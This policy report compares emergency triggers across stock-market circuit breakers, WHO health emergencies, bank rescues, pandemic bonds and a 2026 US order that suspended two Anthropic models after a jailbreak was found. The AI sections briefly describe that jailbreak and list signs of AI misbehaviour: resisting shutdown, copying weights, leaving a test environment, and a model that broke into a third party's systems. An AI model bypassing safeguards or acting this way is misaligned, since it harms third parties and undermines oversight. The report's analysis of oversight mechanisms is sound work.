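With a breaker, the market closes as soon as the price falls to (1 − α)S₀, where S₀ is the opening price and α is the permitted fall, and stays closed until the end of the period. An investor who still owes money at that point cannot sell, whatever news arrives, and may end up owing more than the shares are worth. The model's investors will not accept any risk of ruin, because they value wealth by its logarithm, which falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. So the optimists must have repaid all their borrowing by the time the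 market closes. They can do that only by selling shares to the pessimists, who won't pay more than they think the shares are worth. The price at closure therefore reflects only the pessimists' opinion. In the invented example, it would have to be $90 instead of $106.

In this model, the optimists, who have invested borrowed money, start to sell and repay their loans as the threshold approaches. They would have held on if they had been sure they could sell later. Each piece of bad news then lowers the price both because the share is worth less and because the market is more likely to close. Prices therefore swing more widely near the threshold, which makes it easier to reach.

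The effect is negligible far from the threshold and disappears at the very edge, where the price would have crossed the line anyway. It is stronger when the pessimists hold less of the wealth, a result that surprised the researchers. The price then has further to fall. In the example, if each group held half the wealth, the ordinary price would be $100, and the fall to $90 would be $10 instead of $16.

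In the model, tightening the breaker's threshold makes very large gaps between a day's highest and lowest prices rarer, but it makes medium-sized gaps and days of very high volatility more common. Chen and colleagues also warn that a threshold set using data from before the rule existed may be too tight. Nobody was trying to get out of the market ahead of a halt then, so those data make halts look rarer than they will be under the rule.

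These results depend on what the model leaves out. The 2017 version contains no panic and no investors with better information than others, which are the usual reasons for having a breaker. It could hardly find anything but a cost, and its purpose was to measure that cost before anyone added the benefits. The published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, has a more balanced result. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risk or to speculate irrationally. Liu also notes that the model has only one share, so trouble cannot spread between companies, and that investors may borrow freely before the closure but not at all after it.

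The model's most important assumption for a designer is that the market stays closed after a halt. An American halt at 7 per cent lasts only 15 minutes, which an investor with loans can usually survive. In the model, the effects are stronger early in a trading session, when a closure would last longer. By the same reasoning, the pull towards a threshold should be weak if it brings a short pause and strong if it ends trading for the day, as China's second threshold did.

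### Evidence for and against a magnet effect

The researchers tested their predictions on trades from 2013 to 2020 in futures that track the S&P 500. As the market approached the nearest threshold, prices became more volatile, sharp falls became more likely than sharp rises, and trading increased. Vereckey reports that the findings broadly fit the model. They are hard to interpret, though, because a market close to the threshold has usually just fallen a long way and is likely to be volatile whether or not a halt is near.

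Sifat and Mohamad list 33 studies of the magnet effect published up to 2020, of which 21 find one and 12 do not. The count is weaker evidence for the effect than it looks, because most of the studies concern daily price limits on single shares, often in Asia, and few concern market-wide halts. Many use only closing prices, which cannot show what happened in the minutes before a limit was reached. Studies of futures mostly find no effect, and a few find that prices move away from the limit. Sifat and Mohamad say that academics are far from agreement.

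Some of the pull towards a price limit may be deliberate. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2017), in *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect*, describe large investors who push a share up to its daily maximum and sell it the next day at a profit. This strategy doesn't depend on investors fearing that they will be unable to trade once the price reaches the limit.

Studies of the two days in 2016 when China's circuit breaker was triggered have produced conflicting results. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (Wong, Kong and Li) finds that the breaker did draw prices towards the level that triggered a halt. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* (Jian, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) finds that, in index futures, neither volatility nor the chance of a fall changed as a halt approached, although sudden price jumps became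 more likely. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues) looks at the breaker's effects more broadly and concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news. All three studies rely on the same four triggers in one week.

The Working Group argues that March 2020 is evidence against a magnet effect under the American rule. On 11 March the index fell 6.07 per cent and no further. On the halt days it kept falling after trading resumed, to lows that had no obvious connection with the 7 or 13 per cent thresholds. The first observation is relevant but covers only one day. The second is weaker evidence, because a magnet effect concerns how prices reach a threshold, not what they do after the halt. Three of the halts also came within six minutes of the opening, leaving almost no trading in which to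 look for a rush. The group draws no conclusion about the 20 per cent threshold, which no fall has reached since the rule took effect. Under the model, the pull should be strongest there, because it is the only American threshold that closes the market for the day.

Academic studies of the same month mostly support the exchanges' view, with reservations. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, announced its own study in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. Its summary, carried by John Lothian News, reports that traders held back just before the halts instead of rushing to sell, and that trading costs fell afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after reopening, but so did buying of the shares that had fallen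 furthest. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, by Dong, Chen and colleagues, examines nine halts in six countries that month. Price movements sped up before most halts, as a magnet effect would predict, but trading volume fell in most cases, which does not suggest a rush to sell.

A magnet effect is therefore plausible and probably depends on the design. The evidence for it is better with tight limits and long closures than with a wide threshold followed by a 15-minute pause. Chen advises setting wider thresholds in markets that are normally more volatile, and looking for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on the price level alone. But Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, still call circuit breakers "ill-understood and understudied" after more than three decades of use.

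### Halts that depend on someone's judgement

If the trouble comes from investors knowing exactly when trading will halt, an official who decides case by case might avoid it. Sifat and Mohamad describe work from the 1990s by the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, who argued that discretionary halts should do better than rule-based ones. He later suggested that regulators add some randomness so that well-informed traders could not plan their exit. Regulators and exchanges do have the power to halt trading at their discretion. *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020), a guide from the law firm Shearman & Sterling in the month of the four halts, covers these powers alongside the automatic rules. Australia's exchange has no fixed limits and halts trading at its own discretion or at a company's request.

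In practice, people have also used discretion to loosen safeguards. The New York Stock Exchange's Rule 48, since withdrawn, let exchange officials declare before the opening that they expected extreme volatility. The declaration freed the exchange's market makers, the firms responsible for orderly trading in particular shares, from publishing estimates of opening prices, so that trading could start sooner. The exchange used the rule on 24 August 2015, which left investors with less information about opening prices on a morning when they badly needed it.

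The London Metal Exchange had automatic price bands too, but its staff could change them. In the early hours of 8 March 2022 the price of nickel more than doubled and passed $100,000 a tonne, as companies that had bet on a lower price rushed to buy. Managers suspended nickel trading that morning, and the exchange cancelled the day's trades. The market stayed shut for more than a week.

In March 2025 the UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, fined the exchange £9.2 million. It found that only fairly junior staff were on duty overnight, that they had not been trained to recognise a disorderly market, and that they had relaxed the automatic bands, which let the price climb faster. The exchange had both a rule and people who could act, but the people with the least authority were able to weaken the rule. They probably didn't think of this as an emergency decision, because adjusting the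 bands was a routine part of their job.

After the cancellations, two trading firms, Elliott and Jane Street, sued the exchange over lost profits. The High Court rejected both claims in November 2023. Only Elliott appealed, and it lost in October 2024. American options exchanges also cancelled trades in March 2020, but those trades were made after a publicly visible halt. In London, traders learned only afterwards that a whole morning's trades would be cancelled. An exchange that wanted to avoid a repeat could let junior staff tighten a limit or stop trading, but require a senior manager's approval to loosen a limit.

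### What carries over to AI

Stock-market circuit breakers rely on share prices, which are public, change continuously and are not in dispute. Anyone can check whether the S&P 500 has fallen 7 per cent. No measure of danger from AI has these properties yet. Developers hold most of the relevant information and outsiders get it in occasional reports, and people who read the same report disagree about how serious the events were.

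The exchanges could also test a threshold against history. The S&P 500 fell at least 7 per cent below its previous close on 16 days between 1962 and early 2021, so they could estimate how often a halt would occur, though investors may react to the rule itself. Even with decades of data, the exchanges set one threshold too tight and the next too loose, and nobody has a comparable record of AI emergencies.

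A trading halt also directly stops the fall that triggers it, because prices on an exchange cannot fall while nobody is trading there. Switching off an AI service may not undo what its agents have already done or stop copies that someone else is running. A false activation would also matter more, because a 15-minute trading halt does little harm to most investors, while even a short interruption to an AI service could do harm if a hospital relies on it.

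As in stock markets, people will prepare for a trigger they know about. If a regulator announces that it will shut down an AI service when a published danger score reaches 80, companies that depend on the service may hurry to finish their work on it when the score reaches 75, adding to the load just when its operators want less activity. As in the model of Chen and colleagues, users can see the threshold approaching and stand to lose a lot if the shutdown catches them. If only the developer can see the score, customers won't rush, but the developer still might, for instance by finishing a training run early. A short first halt with a fixed end would give everyone less reason to hurry than a shutdown of unknown length.

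The exchanges' regular tests would also be worth copying. Exchanges test the market-wide halt four times a year, and preparing for a 2019 test revealed that they had different plans for reopening the day after a 20 per cent fall. An AI regulator could find such disagreements by having developers, cloud providers and hospitals practise a shutdown and a restart.

The closest parallel would be a market in which AI agents trade with one another, as *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes. The market's operator could count transactions every second and publish the total, much as exchanges publish prices. But the agents might learn the threshold and act before it was reached, and they could do so faster than any human trader.

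## Letting officials decide: health emergencies and the June 2026 order on two AI models

Nobody can calculate the danger of an epidemic every second, as a computer calculates the S&P 500, so governments have left the decision to declare an international health emergency to one person, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO). Directors-General have made that decision about several very different diseases since 2009, and their record shows both when official judgement works and how it goes wrong.

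### How the WHO declares an emergency

The Director-General's power comes from the International Health Regulations, a legally binding agreement among nearly all the world's governments, which adopted the present version in 2005. The regulations define a "public health emergency of international concern" as an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response.

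The process starts with a rule for reporting suspicious outbreaks. A country must notify the WHO within 24 hours if its officials answer yes to at least two of four questions: whether the outbreak's effect on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread abroad, and whether other countries are likely to restrict travel or trade because of it.

The remaining steps depend on human judgment. The Director-General consults the affected country and, if an emergency seems possible, convenes a committee of outside experts from a standing roster. The Director-General weighs the committee's advice alongside the country's information, the scientific evidence and the likely disruption to travel, and can reject the advice. The committee cannot meet until the Director-General calls it.

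A declaration lets the Director-General issue temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless renewed. Governments do not have to follow them, so the declaration works mainly as a public signal. Other governments often respond by restricting travel from the affected country, even when the WHO advises against it. A country may therefore suffer for reporting an outbreak honestly, and the Director-General knows this when deciding whether to declare an emergency.

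### Five outbreaks compared

| Outbreak | First reported | Committee first met | Emergency declared | Days from report to declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 6 August 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 October 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 22 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
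| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 June 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 |

In West Africa in 2014, nearly all of the delay in declaring an emergency came before the expert committee met. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity treating many of the patients, warned in June that the epidemic was out of control. The Associated Press later obtained internal e-mails in which WHO officials worried that a declaration could anger the affected countries, hurt their economies or interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. The committee took two days once it met. By then the countries had reported more than 1,700 cases and 932 deaths, and the epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people. An independent panel that reviewed the WHO's response in 2015 called the delay unjustifiable.

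On 22 and 23 January 2020 the committee's members disagreed about whether the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan was already an international emergency. Several thought it was too early to declare one, given that there was no intermediate level of alert. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, reconvened the committee a week later and declared the emergency on 30 January. Between 23 and 30 January confirmed cases rose from 581 to 7,818, doubling about every two days, though part of the rise came from better testing.

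The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the pandemic at the request of the WHO's member states, concluded in 2021 that the outbreak probably met the criteria by the first meeting. It also called February 2020 a lost month, because many governments did little after the declaration. Declaring the emergency at the first meeting would have saved a week at most, and governments might have wasted much of that week too.

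The emergency committee on mpox advised against a declaration in June 2022. When it met again in July, nine members were against and six in favour, and Tedros declared the emergency anyway, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support. By then there were more than 16,000 reported cases in 75 countries and territories, and five deaths. People can reasonably call the declaration late, given the spread, or excessive, given how few people had died. Either way, it shows why one person should have the final say, since a divided committee can argue indefinitely.

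### Whether the committees are paralysed

*An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees and Public Health Emergency of International Concern Designations* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) covers 66 committee statements on nine outbreaks. It examines which parts of the legal definition of an emergency each committee relied on: whether the event was extraordinary, whether it could spread between countries, and whether it required a coordinated response. The committees often interpreted these criteria vaguely and applied them inconsistently. In many statements, they did not explain which criteria the outbreak met.

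That is a different fault from slowness, which the researchers did not measure, but the two can be connected. The Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo is the clearest case. In April 2019 the committee advised against a declaration partly because it saw no added benefit in one, although the legal definition does not require a benefit. In June, after cases had crossed into Uganda, the committee accepted that there was a health emergency in the region but found that the outbreak still did not meet all three criteria. The Director-General did not declare the emergency until July, by which time more than 1,600 people had died.

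The committee reasonably worried that a declaration might lead neighbouring countries to close their borders, making the response harder. If that is a good reason to wait, the governments that wrote the regulations could have made it a criterion. Because they had not, outsiders could not tell whether the committee doubted the danger or doubted that declaring an emergency would help.

The charge that emergency committees are paralysed fits some cases much better than others. The committee on H1N1 advised declaring an emergency on the day it met, and some European politicians later accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger. The committee on Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease, met ten times between 2013 and 2015 and never advised a declaration. MERS did not become a pandemic, so the committee's refusals look sound. The number of refusals alone therefore does not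 show whether a committee was paralysed or cautious.

In January 2020, several members complained that they could only say yes or no. Governments partly addressed this in 2024 by amending the regulations to add a "pandemic emergency" level above the existing one, and the change took effect in September 2025. They did not add a lower level for an outbreak that is alarming but not yet an emergency, although the 2015 Ebola panel had recommended one.

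### A bank rescue decided in a weekend

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, announced on Wednesday 8 March 2023 that it had lost about $1.8 billion selling securities and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and tried to withdraw about $100 billion more on Friday morning. California's regulator closed the bank that day and handed it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

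The FDIC insures deposits only up to $250,000, and about 94 per cent of the bank's deposits were uninsured. At 6:15 p.m. on Sunday 12 March, the FDIC, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve announced that all depositors would have their money on Monday morning. They gave the same guarantee to customers of Signature Bank, which New York's regulator had closed that day. The Federal Reserve also offered other banks loans against the face value of their bonds, so that they would not have to sell the bonds at a loss.

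Officials moved this quickly largely because Congress had settled the procedure decades before. The FDIC must normally deal with a failed bank at the least cost to its insurance fund. It can make an exception if following that rule would seriously harm the economy or financial stability and the exception would reduce that harm. At least two thirds of the FDIC's board and two thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend the exception, and the Treasury Secretary must approve it after consulting the president. Officials therefore knew that weekend who was in charge and what the legal test was. They had also used the exception in the 2008 financial crisis, and the insurance fund already held the money.

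The timing also helped. The bank was closed, so its customers could not withdraw any more money while officials talked. Officials also had a clear deadline, because everyone knew that markets and other banks would open on Monday and that companies unable to reach their deposits would soon miss payroll.

The final decision took two days, but the warning signs had existed for much longer. The Federal Reserve's own review, led by its vice chair Michael Barr and published in April 2023, found that supervisors had known of serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank and had not forced it to fix them. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed. Critics also object that the guarantee protected large companies that had knowingly kept uninsured deposits. No one can show whether a wider panic would have followed without the guarantee.

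### Three days after release

Officials had no such procedure ready when they intervened against an AI model in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted organisations that used it to find weaknesses in their own software.

According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak, but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those of other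 companies.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said the company learned at 1 p.m. on Friday that it had 90 minutes to take both models down. An official gave a different account, saying the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* reports that the effort lasted around 24 hours.

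The formal order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

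Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports, citing a US official, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline. According to the official, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

### An export control that worked as a shutdown

Lutnick used export-control law, which Congress wrote to regulate the transfer of goods, software and technical knowledge to foreigners. Nobody declared an emergency, so the limits on emergency declarations, such as an expiry date or a vote by the legislature, did not apply. The order still had a similar effect to a discretionary declaration, because it imposed a new duty that day based on one official's judgement.

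Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two grounds in the letter. The first is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second lets the department tell a company privately, in what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence because its product might reach a foreign military-intelligence service.

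Lawyers have doubted both the reach of these powers and the way Lutnick used them. In its published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department did not treat remote use of software on someone else's servers as an export, provided that the software's code or technology stayed where it was. Most customers use Fable 5 this way. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Mayer Brown found a factual basis in the public record for fearing foreign military-intelligence services, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but no precedent for a licence rule that covered every foreigner in the world for that reason.

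### The reasons the government gave

Officials gave several reasons, and each implied a different condition for ending the order. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an administration official said another company's claim to have jailbroken the model had prompted the action. The same official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national-security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

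Anthropic could end the order by fixing the jailbreak if that was the problem, but nothing it did would be enough if the problem was the government's own defences. A jailbreak of the public version also has little bearing on which foreign organisations could use Mythos 5, whose customers Anthropic chose.

The foreign-intelligence reason fits better with an earlier dispute over those customers. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, describe officials' alarm when Anthropic added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links with China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Relations were already bad because Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance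 or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had labelled it a supply-chain risk. This history doesn't prove that officials acted in bad faith, but it leaves open whether they issued the order because of Amazon's report or whether the report only gave them an opportunity to issue it.

Officials also blamed the company's conduct. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Sacks also said the administration acted "reluctantly", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. If his account is right, Lutnick tried persuasion first and used compulsion only when it failed, as a careful official should.

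### Anthropic's claim of a misunderstanding

Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. In its statement of 12 June, it described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It said that the government had given it only spoken evidence and that the vulnerabilities found were minor and already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reports tests in which several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, including one of its smallest, could do the same.

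Anthropic was judging its own product with a lot of money at stake, but others supported it. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, thought the government's response was far out of line with the findings. More than 80 security specialists signed an open letter asking officials to lift the restrictions. *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), by AI Village, a group that helped draft the letter, accepts that states may regulate AI companies but calls for a more grounded and transparent process.

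The tests show that Amazon's demonstration was weak, but they do not by themselves show that the technique was harmless, because a method that unlocks a trivial task might also unlock a dangerous one. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos 5. The government did its own tests, according to the US official who spoke to Axios, but it has not published results that would let outsiders compare the two. If Anthropic is right, the order was a false activation as far as the jailbreak was concerned. The fear of foreign intelligence services is harder to judge, because it depends on who was trying to get access.

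### No published criterion

Officials hinted at a threshold. One told Axios that no other company's model was a national-security threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration. Nobody published a test for that level. A person familiar with the matter called the result a "de-facto licensing regime", although President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary testing scheme and explicitly avoided licences. Anthropic had used the voluntary route, working with the government on testing before the launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release.

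Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the letter, its reasons or its legal basis. Such secrecy was normal for is-informed letters, which usually concern sales to particular foreign buyers, but it was much harder to defend for an order that took a product away from hundreds of millions of people.

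Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with twelve questions, including whether the department had tested every model against the same standard, when it first told Anthropic of its concerns, what would lead it to rescind the order, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They offered to hear the answers in a classified session.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, partly defended the decision at a House hearing reported by S&P Global (2026) in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When a congresswoman pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in the department. He confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the law required none. He added that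 companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit their models if they did not follow the voluntary route.

### Eighteen days to undo it

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and its staff met officials almost daily. The company believed it had already solved the problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the NSA disagreed and required further fixes, the US official told Axios. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old safeguards did. The company says the center's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with the official's account.

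On 26 June Lutnick let a list of named organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, but Fable 5 stayed restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and that nobody explained how Anthropic had met the government's concerns. He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

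Lutnick had imposed the order about a day after Jassy's call, without formal sign-off from other departments. Lifting it took 18 days, as agency heads gave their approval one by one. Unlike a short stock-market halt, the order had no fixed end and no deadline for a decision, so the models stayed off until enough people agreed to switch them on.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that the easing left open which risks justify intervention and how imperfect a model's safeguards may be. Anthropic similarly said that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It has proposed scoring jailbreaks by severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. On 26 June, at the government's request but without an export order, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners.

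### Signs of bad discretion

An assessor can look for delays by recording four dates: when a warning reached someone with the power to act, when the deciding body first met, when it decided, and when the measure took effect. A long gap before the first meeting, as in West Africa in 2014, suggests that whoever had the power to call it was responsible for the delay. A long gap after that meeting, as in eastern Congo, suggests that members disagree about the test or have added to it without saying so. The assessor also needs dates for the end of the measure, since an official who acts in a day may take weeks to reverse a mistake.

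A measure looks excessive when it is much wider than the stated danger. Lutnick named intelligence services in a few countries as the danger, but his order covered Anthropic's foreign employees and its Canadian customers, and in practice every American too. The assessor should ask which narrower steps officials considered, such as a deadline of several days for a fix, and whether they ran the same test on competing products. Neither answer is in the public record of the June case.

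The assessor can check whether a decision was adequately explained by asking whether a competitor could have worked out in advance if the order would apply to it. OpenAI, which had its own model awaiting release, had no access to the talks between Anthropic and the White House. It is also a warning sign when officials give different reasons from one another, or reasons that fit an earlier dispute better than the current event. Officials may have to keep a hacking technique secret, but they can usually publish the level of ability that concerns them and what a company must do to have the order lifted.

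The outcome is a poor guide to whether an official decided well. If no catastrophe follows, acting looks excessive even if it prevented one, and if disaster follows, waiting looks like paralysis even if the evidence at the time was thin. Judging the decision requires a record, made at the time, of what the decision-makers knew. Congress had required such a record for the bank rescue. The two boards had to put their recommendations in writing, the Treasury Secretary had to document the decision, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had to review it afterwards.

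## Choosing what an AI trigger should measure

An automatic trigger and an official both need some sign that an emergency has begun. One sign is harm that has already happened, such as deaths or financial losses. Another is an AI system's behaviour, such as leaving its test environment, resisting a shutdown or copying its own weights to another computer. A government could also use capability, meaning what a system can do in a test, whether or not anyone has yet used that ability to cause harm.

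### Comparing harm, behaviour and capability

Unlike a share index, many signs of an AI emergency are hard for outsiders to check or need interpretation. Some also give much more warning than others.

| Signal | Lead time | Who holds the data | Can an outsider verify it? | Can people read it without interpretation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm already done | None for the first victims | Hospitals, police, insurers and affected companies | Usually, after an investigation | The number of deaths, yes, but not whether AI caused them |
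| System behaviour | Minutes to weeks, if somebody notices | The developer or operator, and sometimes the victim | Only with the system's logs, unless it has reached other people's computers | Copied weights, mostly; resistance to a shutdown, often not |
| Capability | Weeks or months, if the developer tests before release | The developer and any testers it lets in | Only with access to the model and the test | The score, yes, but not what it means for safety |

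Harm is the easiest signal to defend in public, but it appears after the other signals. Proving that AI caused the harm can also take longer than counting the victims, because criminals were hacking companies and making poisons before they had AI.

A trigger based on an AI system's behaviour works only if somebody is monitoring that behaviour. Anthropic took at least twelve weeks to find out that one of its models had broken into a third party's systems. Behaviour can also be hard to interpret, since an agent that keeps running after a stop command may be resisting the command or may never have received it.

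Measuring capability can give the most warning, because a developer can test a model before releasing it. But an emergency is supposed to end, and if a government declared one because a model could break into well-defended networks, the reason for declaring it would still hold a year later. A high score on a capability test is therefore a better reason for permanent precautions, such as limiting who can use the model, than for temporary powers.

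### Pandemic bonds that waited for deaths

The World Bank once built an automatic trigger that measured almost nothing but harm. After the slow response to Ebola in West Africa, it set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016 to get money quickly to the world's poorest countries. For the insurance part of the facility, the bank sold bonds to investors and made similar contracts with insurers in July 2017, worth up to $425 million in all. If an epidemic met a list of conditions, the investors would lose some or all of their money and the poorest countries would receive it.

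The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions a coronavirus outbreak had to meet. At least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak, and there had to be at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the bank. At least two countries had to have 20 deaths each, more than 20 per cent of all cases had to be confirmed, and the number of cases had to be growing exponentially.

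The company AIR Worldwide used the WHO's figures to check the growth condition. For each week it also needed the following week's figures, and it published its result three days after that. COVID-19 first met the condition in the two weeks beginning 31 March 2020, and AIR's report is dated 16 April. On 27 April, 88 days after the WHO had declared an international emergency, the facility's steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries. The last of the money did not reach them until September.

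The cost of such a wait depends on how fast the epidemic grows. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, cites WHO estimates that an effective response to Ebola in 2014 would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that. If the cost grew at a steady rate, it doubled about every 18 days, and the 12-week condition alone would have let it grow about 25-fold. The estimates are rough, but even in a much slower epidemic, the cost would have grown beyond what the payout could cover.

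The pandemic bonds paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo because too few people had died in any other country, according to GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*. The outbreak had killed 2,169 people by the time of the article. The same facility also had a cash fund, from which its steering body could approve payments at its discretion. That fund paid $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in Congo, within days of approval.

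In its defence, the World Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, 0.62 per cent of the world total, when COVID-19 met the conditions. By that measure, the money came early. But reported cases depend on testing, and the Center for Global Development objects that countries with weak health systems cannot accurately record deaths either. A low count may therefore mean that a country has few cases or does few tests.

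The bank had chosen the conditions with the WHO, using data on past outbreaks. According to *Consider inequality*, an article on the unequal effects of COVID-19, only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met them. *The devil's in the detail*, an appraisal of ways to finance pandemic response, quotes Lawrence Summers, a former chief economist of the bank, calling the facility "an embarrassing mistake". The bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020.

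An independent company could calculate the conditions from published figures, an advantage that AI triggers lack. Investors who stood to lose money would hardly have accepted anything vaguer. Nobody could dispute whether the conditions had been met, but they could be met only after hundreds of people had died.

### Bank capital as a late warning

American bank regulators have a much older trigger with a similar fault. After critics accused them of acting too late in the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, Congress required them in 1991 to act whenever a bank's capital fell below set levels. Capital is a bank's assets minus its debts, and it absorbs losses before depositors do. The rule, called prompt corrective action, sorts banks into five categories. A bank becomes undercapitalised if, for example, its total capital drops below 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, and it must then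 produce a plan to rebuild its capital. If a stricter measure, tangible equity, falls to 2 per cent of assets, regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days.

The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the rule's first serious test. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the results in *Bank Regulation* (2011). Between 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the deposit insurance fund money, with a median loss of 27.7 per cent of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without crossing a capital threshold, with a median loss of 29.1 per cent. After allowing for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that the rule might have reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

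The rule reacted late because it measured capital, and borrowers stop repaying their loans before the losses show up in a bank's capital. At the start of 2008, bad loans made up 4.54 per cent of assets at banks that later failed, mostly in 2009 and 2010, and 1.25 per cent at healthy banks. GAO built a statistical model from bad loans, earnings, capital and several other indicators. Using figures from early 2008, the model estimated about a 20 per cent chance of failure within a year for banks that later failed without crossing a capital threshold, compared with about 3 per cent for healthy banks.

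GAO had already described capital as a lagging indicator in 1991 and did so again in 2007.

Regulators also had better information than the rule used. GAO found that regulators had put 82.5 per cent of 252 failed banks on a watch list in the two years before they failed, typically 631 days ahead. In many cases the regulators then took no enforcement action, or took it only in the last days before the failure. They were free to wait despite the early signs, and most of the damage was done by the time the rule forced them to act.

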